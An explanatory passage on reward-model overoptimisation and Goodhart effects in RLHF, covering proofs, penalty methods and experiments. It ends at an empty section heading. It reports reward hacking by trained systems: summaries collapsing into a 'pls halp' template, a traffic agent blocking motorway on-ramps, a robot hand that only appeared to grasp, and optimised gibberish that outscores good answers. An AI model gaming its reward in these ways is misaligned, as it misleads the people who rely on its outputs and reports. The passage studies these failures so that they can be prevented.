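Selecting answers by a noisy score often still raises their true value, though more slowly than the score. Further optimisation makes answers worse only if the score ranks some bad answers above good ones and the optimiser starts to select more of those bad answers.

### An example with three answers

Gans gives an example in which a prompt has just three possible answers, here called A, B and C.

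| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy is good by ordinary standards. Its correlation with the true value is 0.88 over the starting policy's answers, because A and B make up 98% of those answers and the proxy ranks them correctly. But it gives the highest score to C, the worst answer.

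RLHF's exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βR), with these results.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

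At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which improves the answers. By β = 30, B has almost disappeared, and the proxy score can rise further only if C replaces A. The proxy score keeps rising, while the average true value eventually approaches 0.4, far below its starting point.

C takes over slowly because its score is only 0.02 higher than A's. If C were a hundred times rarer at the start, it would still overtake A, but about 230 units of β later. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest score however small its lead, so the true value falls sooner. The average true value is 0.84 for n = 4, 0.76 for n = 16 and 0.47 for n = 100.

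### The condition for a fall

A small increase δ in β multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + δ(R − average R). The average true value therefore changes at the rate

d(average V)/dβ = Cov(V, R)

where the covariance is over the answers that the policy gives at that moment. True value falls exactly when, among those answers, higher scores tend to go with lower true value. In the example the covariance starts out positive and becomes negative at about β = 29. A correlation measured before training shows which way the true value will move at first, but not what happens later.

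Suppose the proxy R is V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Then e^(βR) = e^(βV) · e^(βX), so reweighting changes the distributions of V and X separately and leaves them independent. The covariance of V with the proxy is therefore the variance of V, which is never negative. Under this kind of training, independent error can't make the true value fall, however large β is.

This argument assumes that the average of e^(βR) over the starting policy is finite, which rules out errors with very heavy tails. It also assumes that the error is independent of V, which is usually not true of systematic errors in human ratings.

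### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose the true value V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. The chance of an error above 20 is then 1 in 8,000, while the chance of a true value above 20 is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. Nearly every answer that scores above 20 therefore does so because of its error, and its true value is ordinary.

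Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of V, that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and that the error meets a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. Under these assumptions, as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the answers above it returns to the average for all answers. An answer with true value v needs an error of at least t − v to reach a threshold of t. When t is large and the error's tail is nearly flat, errors of at least t − v are hardly more common than errors of at least t, so answers with high and low true values are almost equally likely to pass. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the answers above the threshold grows indefinitely.

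*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* plots a case in which the true value, V, rises and then falls. V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is always positive and has a standard deviation of only 0.0135, but it follows a power law, with the chance of an error above x falling as x^(−2.5). The proxy's correlation with V is 0.999. The table gives values calculated from the same formulas.

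| Minimum proxy score | Answers that qualify | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 190 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 6,200 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 35 million | 0.52 |

Selecting the top 0.5 per cent of answers by rating gives nearly the best possible answers, but much stricter selection loses almost all of the gain. To reach a rating threshold of 10, an answer worth 1 needs an error of 9, while a worthless answer needs an error of 10. An error of 10 is only about a quarter less likely than an error of 9.

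The average never falls below 0.5, where it started. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of V can cancel the benefit of selection, but they don't make the selected answers worse than unselected ones. If V has a heavier tail than the error, high scores mostly come from high true values, so the proxy works very well at the extremes.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent this

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty doesn't limit the average score. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

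To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Since these answers score at least t, they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/P(score > t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. The table uses c = 10 and scores that exceed t with probability 1/t³. In every row, the average score rises by about 15. The last column is for an alternative penalty explained below.

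| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising their average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

In the last row, the policy gives almost exactly the same answers as before, so the average true value can hardly have changed (unless V is itself heavy-tailed). A developer would see a much higher reward and a tiny KL divergence, but the answers would be no better.

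The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the second row, only one answer in a billion is above the threshold before training, so training might never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too.

A different penalty closes this loophole. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

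D_α(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log(average of (π/π₀)^α over answers from π₀)

Raising the probability ratio to a power heavily penalises turning a one-in-a-billion answer into a one-in-a-hundred answer. In the table, the Rényi divergence rises as the KL divergence falls.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. Their theorem covers scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ, which includes many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. For a limit of ε, the rise is at most of order (ε + constant)^(1/θ). The best policy under this limit differs from that of RLHF, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor exponential in its score. When the divergence has order α =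 2, the best policy drops every answer that scores below a cutoff and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

Best-of-n sampling is safer than RLHF in this respect, because it can't make any answer more than n times as common. Zhang and colleagues show that its average score grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ).

These results limit the proxy score but not the loss of true value. In the three-answer example, every score lies between 0 and 1, so there is no tail, yet the true value still falls by almost half.

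### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used a search method designed for attacking language models to find text with very high scores. The best text it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, about the same as best-of-n sampling with n = 1.7 million. Yet the average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might still find something worse, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

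Gao and colleagues found that heavy optimisation lowered the true reward in their experiments, which the next section describes. If reward models are light-tailed, the theorem about KL penalties doesn't explain this result. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward models' errors depend on the true value.

Developers can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of the reward. This works badly if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. If a stock-trading program's reward has a lower limit, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, which leaves the program no incentive to avoid the ruinous loss more than the large one.

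### Errors that depend on the true value

Errors can do unlimited harm even if they average zero at every level of true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves this with an example in which the true value, V, is never positive and has no lower bound. The error has the same variance at every V, but its tail is heavier when V is lower. As selection gets stricter, the highest scores come from the answers with the heaviest-tailed errors, which are the worst ones, so the average true value of the selected answers falls without limit.

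The problem can also occur when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a normally distributed true value V with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores all come from this noisy middle range, so the average true value stops improving as selection gets stricter, even though the errors are unbiased. The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0, but it is 1, because answers with a higher V still tend to score higher within that range.

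The error in human ratings can easily depend on the quality of the answer, because raters can overlook mistakes only in answers that contain them. If the policy can produce wrong answers that look better than the right ones, selecting strongly for high ratings will yield more of them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also simulates a recommendation system that changes what its users want. The designers' measure of user satisfaction underestimates how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, this measure had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction achieved an actual satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. The paper presents the example as suggestive, not as strong evidence about real systems.

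### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out some of what people care about. In their model, a person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low.

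A simple case shows how further optimisation can lower the true value. Suppose an assistant has ten hours to write a report. It spends *a* hours on presentation and *b* hours on checking facts, and the report's true value is log *a* + log *b*. Raters see only the presentation, so the proxy is *a*.

| Hours on presentation | Hours on checking | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
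| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

At first, the assistant uses spare time to improve presentation, so the true value rises without any loss of checking time. Once all ten hours are in use, every extra minute on presentation means one less minute of checking. The best split would be five hours on each, for a true value of 3.2.

The raters in this example are completely accurate about presentation. Their error comes entirely from what they can't see.

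How bad the outcome gets depends on the utility function. If the true value were √a + √b, spending all ten hours on presentation would give 3.2, compared with 4.5 for the best split and 2.8 at the start. The omission would waste much of the possible improvement but still leave the report better than before. Utility falls without limit only if losing the neglected attribute is unboundedly bad and nothing the proxy measures can make up for it.

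Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that results can improve if the reward refers to the full state of the world or if the person can update it over time. In the example, someone who noticed that checking had fallen below two hours could add checking to the reward before much harm was done.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a program controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers, and its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The program learned to block a motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. A stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it has waited, but its journey time keeps growing. Measured by total journey time, the result was about 25 times as bad as the human-like driving the program started from.

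A proxy can also include everything that matters but give slightly too much weight to something that is useful only as a step towards a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent gets more proxy reward by staying there whenever a full cycle would take more than 20 steps. It then never reaches the goal, even though the proxy reward for doing so is 20 times the reward for a step in the intermediate state.

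### How much a designer has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's true preferences a reward must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and assume the agent learns exactly which outcomes it can bring about and picks the one with the highest reward.

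They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues a random goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two baselines.

In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of all the others. Let q be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, p the chance that any particular outcome turns out to be achievable, and v the required chance of a safe result. The reward must then contain at least

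(1/p) · [v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and designers want a 50% chance of safety, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the total is 4 million bits. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons, or 4 billion if the chance is one in a billion.

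The proof divides the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The designers don't know which, so the reward has to rank a safe outcome highest in a typical group. Raising the chance of a safe top outcome from 0.1% to 50% takes about 4 bits per group. Since the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, and the bits needed for each group add up.

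The theorem's weak point is its assumption that outcomes are independent, so that learning that one house fire is bad gives no information about other house fires. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. In this version, p is the chance that the agent can reach the most achievable group. They argue that p would stay tiny, because if the agent can't reach one outcome in a group, it probably can't reach similar ones either.

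This is doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could almost always find a way to keep every hospital supplied with power. If people's preferences mostly concern conditions like that, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem is more worrying if safety depends on a very large number of fine distinctions that don't follow from one another.

The bound is also only a minimum. A reward could contain far more information and still be unsafe, because that information might concern the wrong outcomes.

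Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the reward contains very little information. For any positive number of bits, there is a reward containing no more than that much information, and a level of optimisation pressure, at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without information. The only condition is that equally promising policies chosen without information sometimes differ in true value. The covariance rule above explains why. If the proxy correlates positively with the true value at the start, a little optimisation raises the true value, as happened between β = 0 and β = 30 in the three-answer example. The theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is or how a developer would know when to stop.

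### Approximation or generalisation

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Thomas Kwa disagree about where Goodhart effects come from. Wentworth says they come from failed generalisation rather than approximation. Kwa defends the model used in the heavy-tail theorems, in which the proxy is the true value plus an error.

A short calculation supports Wentworth's side. Suppose that the proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible answer. Let a be the answer with the highest proxy score and b the truly best answer. Then

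V(a) ≥ R(a) − ε ≥ R(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

so maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε. An approximation that is good everywhere is safe to optimise, however hard the search. In the three-answer example the largest error is 0.28, so the loss can't exceed 0.56, and it is in fact 0.5. A large loss requires a large error somewhere, typically among answers unlike the ones on which people built or tested the proxy.

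In the model of value plus error, errors need not be small everywhere. An error can have a small standard deviation and no maximum, as in the power-law example, where the proxy's correlation with V was 0.999. People would normally call such a proxy a good approximation, but strict selection still picks out its worst errors.

An account based on generalisation rejects a different assumption, that errors are independent of the true value and come from one fixed distribution. On this view, a reward model makes large errors on unfamiliar text because nothing in its training data determined the right score. The shape of the error distribution on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the model scores strange ones.

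The dispute is partly about whether "approximation" means being close on average or close everywhere. If value plus independent error is the right model, developers can learn a lot from measuring how heavy the tails are, but if failed generalisation is the main cause, they need to check the proxy on the answers that optimisation produces. The evidence on reward models favours the second approach, since their scores look light-tailed and Kwa and colleagues themselves say the independence assumption seems to be violated in practice.

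Neither description quite fits the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The reward model generalised correctly. In most attempts to pick something up, a movement that looks like a grasp is one, but training produced a movement that only looked like one.

### Limits on the loss

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs no assumption about tails or independence. It uses the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting policy's answers. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true value over those answers, and sd is the standard deviation over them, then for any policy that gives only answers the starting policy could have given,

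(gain in V)/sd(V) ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in R)/sd(R) − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof measures V and R in standard deviations and splits R into r times V and a remainder. Under the starting policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any gain in R beyond that must come from V.

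For the three-answer example, where r = 0.88, the guarantee works out as follows.

| β | Guaranteed average true value | Actual average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

A developer who stopped where the guarantee was highest, at about β = 35, would have stopped close to the true peak.

To use the guarantee, the developer has to estimate r by measuring the true value of a sample of the starting policy's answers. If the only available measurements are ratings from people with a shared bias, this estimate is the correlation between R and H, and the guarantee applies to the human rating instead of the true value.

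The guarantee can also be too cautious. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true value, but the formula never guarantees any improvement.

They tested penalties based on this result in five settings, three of which appear below. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

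| | Traffic | Blood sugar control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not tested |

In the blood-sugar task, a program gave insulin to simulated patients, and its proxy put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A penalty on actions worked badly because each slight reduction in dose looks like a small change, but many of them together move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty applied to how often the program reached each combination of blood-sugar level and dose, so it captured this drift directly. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of applying a penalty are equivalent.

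These results show each method at its best, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. In the language-model test, the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward in that test was the score from a larger reward model, so the experiment measured protection against model error, not against human raters' errors.

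## Experiments on overoptimised reward models

In an early experiment at OpenAI, people judged the results of overoptimisation directly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF with a KL penalty to train language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts, and paid labellers compared the summaries.

With a suitable penalty, this worked well. Summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) beat the posters' own summaries in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, beat them in 43%.

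The researchers then trained several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare their output with the posters' own summaries. As the penalty became weaker, the labellers' approval first rose and then fell, even though the reward model predicted that it would keep rising.

The most heavily optimised summariser had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point. To match that, best-of-n sampling would have to choose among some 10¹⁰⁹ answers. The model's summaries followed a single template. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp", as it did in many other summaries. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

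In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice. The addition raised the scores of about two thirds of the summaries under a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, but only a quarter under a 6.7-billion-parameter model. This may be a mild form of the error that produced "pls halp".

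Labellers disliked the overoptimised summaries, so the reward model had mispredicted their ratings. The experiment therefore showed a large model error, R − H.

### Replacing the raters with a gold model

Measuring the whole rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions.

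The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to score the answers. They scaled the gold scores so that the language model's answers before optimisation had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

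In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier fall.

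Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these values gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
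| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the position of the peak.)

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about n = 1,400. At n = 60,000 it is still 1.16. If b were 0.1, the peak would be at about n = 200 billion, so a developer using best-of-n would never see the gold reward fall. A proxy can therefore look safe just because the search is too weak to get past the peak.

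The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because they chose it after seeing the full curves. That formula also can't be right near the start of the curve, where it implies an infinite slope.

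Both formulas describe the gold reward, which developers normally can't observe. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a similar formula that fit the proxy score well. To predict a peak, a developer would therefore have to measure real quality at several levels of optimisation and fit the curve to those measurements.

### What moves the peak

Proxies with more parameters did better, because *b* fell smoothly as proxy size grew, making the peak higher and later. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same whatever the proxy's size. Gao and colleagues interpret *b* mainly as the effect of pushing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, which is one of the explanations in the previous section.

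More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Larger proxies didn't need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass the threshold, but that result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to this set-up.

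Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, though it rests on only two sizes. The researchers also warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which none of these models could do.

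A KL penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores, but gold scores were the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the training settings. In the later language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the true reward, but they compared it with unpenalised training that had gone well past the peak, so the two findings are compatible.

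The experiments also show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy score. The methods look more alike when matched by proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had likewise found that, at equal learned reward, human judges rated the two methods' summaries as similar in quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy.

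Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula for reinforcement learning also predicts that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. Each doubling of k would then add the same amount, which fits the diminishing returns that Wang and colleagues describe for this remedy.

### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data at seven penalty strengths, then used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat the human ones.

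Performance rose and then fell in the same way under all three methods. With weak penalties, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. The largest declined less, and hardly at all under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d (the best-of-n formula plus a constant) fit about equally well, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than either exact formula.

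The explanation is that the comparisons don't limit how often the policy gives answers nobody has rated. Direct preference optimisation defines each answer's implied reward from the policy's own probabilities, as (1/β) · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], up to a constant. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting policy gives the first two equally often. Raters compare those two twice, with opposite results, and never see the third. The training loss is then lowest whenever the policy still gives the first two equal probability. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% achieve this, and so do 1%, 1% and 98%.

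Rafailov and colleagues saw this happen in a small simulation with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. During training, both sequences became less likely, including the preferred one, and some sequences outside the data became much more likely.

The usual training statistics did not predict how good a model's summaries would be. Among language models of the same size, the accuracy of a model's implied reward in predicting the preferred summary had no clear relation to the quality of the model's own summaries. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that separate reward models with equal test losses withstand optimisation equally well, so the problem may be worse when one network is both reward model and policy.

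### How much improvement the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a chance p of being relevant to a given prompt, so p reflects how useful comparisons from one prompt are for another. Under these assumptions, no method of learning from the comparisons can gain more than

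σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

One part of this limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so a policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), which gives the term with M.

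The other part comes from the KL budget. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so with a budget of K it can choose among a number of answers roughly proportional to e^K, and the best of them is about σ√(2K) above average. The proof extends this to every policy by using a standard inequality, which limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives σ√(2K).

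Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit. They recommend letting K grow as log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the labels and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

In the theory, exceeding the recommended budget does no harm because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the available data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. The falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured occurred because trained reward models are worse than that ideal.

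The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxy to select among them at many levels of optimisation, and recorded the highest gold reward at any level.

The table shows how well four formulas fit the peaks for the smallest proxy under best-of-n. Each formula has two free coefficients, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

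| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, but √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. It also held when they reweighted answers by the exact solution for RLHF instead of using best-of-n.

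Buying more labels brings diminishing returns. Under the √(log M) formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would add only about 9% of the improvement made between 600 and 300,000. Repeating that improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 150 million if growth follows log M instead. Past a certain point, developers may do better to spend money on a larger reward model, which raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments without extra labels.

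These projections go far beyond the data. The researchers also used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the results don't show whether it would be better to use more prompts with fewer comparisons for each. They haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

### Gibberish with high scores

All these experiments began with a policy that wrote sensible text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction to see how large a reward model's errors can get. Their main target had 8 billion parameters and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

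A language model wrote an answer, and a program replaced each of its tokens according to a fixed rule, which turned the answer into nonsense. One rule shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other looked up each token's number in a different model's vocabulary. The reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to raise that score, with no KL penalty.

| Text | Average score |
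|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Optimised gibberish, wrong vocabulary | 33.6 |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 |

All 800 test outputs from the shuffled version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the shuffled version's output consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages.

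The high scores came from the search rather than from a general tendency to reward nonsense, since random tokens scored badly and the shuffled text averaged −18 before training. The scores could also depend on the whole sequence. With the wrong-vocabulary rule, the first 1,792 tokens of an output scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A second reward model, built on a different language model, had the same weakness.

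These results give reason to be cautious about Kwa and colleagues' evidence that reward models have light-tailed scores. Random sampling would have missed the errors here too, and a different search might have found similar errors in the models they tested.

Ordinary RLHF is unlikely to produce such text, because it starts from fluent answers and normally penalises moving far from them. But the experiment shows that a reward model's high rank on a benchmark of ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it scores other text. Training reward models on adversarial examples makes them harder to exploit, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026).

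### When the gold model is wrong

Anyone can see that optimised gibberish is a bad answer, and labellers noticed what was wrong with "pls halp". Such errors are in principle the easiest to correct, because people notice them when shown the outputs. The experiments above are much less informative about outputs that people wrongly approve of.

In the studies with a gold model, that model supplies the training labels and also scores the results, so it takes the place of both the human rating H and the true value V. Rater error, H − V, is therefore zero by definition, and every fall in the curves comes from model error, R − H. Stiennon and colleagues used real people, but those people also judged the results, so a summary that misled them would have counted as a success.

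Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They note that overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, for instance when labellers choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Their example is the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object.

Suppose a gold model had learned from raters who overrate agreement with the user by half a point. Optimising a proxy trained on its labels would produce more agreeable answers, and the gold score would rise. A larger proxy or more comparisons would bring R closer to H, and the gold-score curve would look better still, even if the answers got worse by the designers' standard. The formulas for proxy size and number of labels therefore apply only to the part of the problem that better prediction of ratings can solve.

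The paper by Gao and colleagues includes an example of a mistaken gold score, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", the usual solution, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 30,000, it was an explanation of how potholes let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so it counted as an improvement in the experiment.

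## Evidence that training on approval misleads people

To test whether training on approval misleads people, researchers have to measure the learned reward R, the human rating H and the true value V separately. R should rise, because training optimises it. If H also rises but V doesn't, the extra approval comes from rater error, which the gold-model experiments couldn't detect.

### More approval, same accuracy

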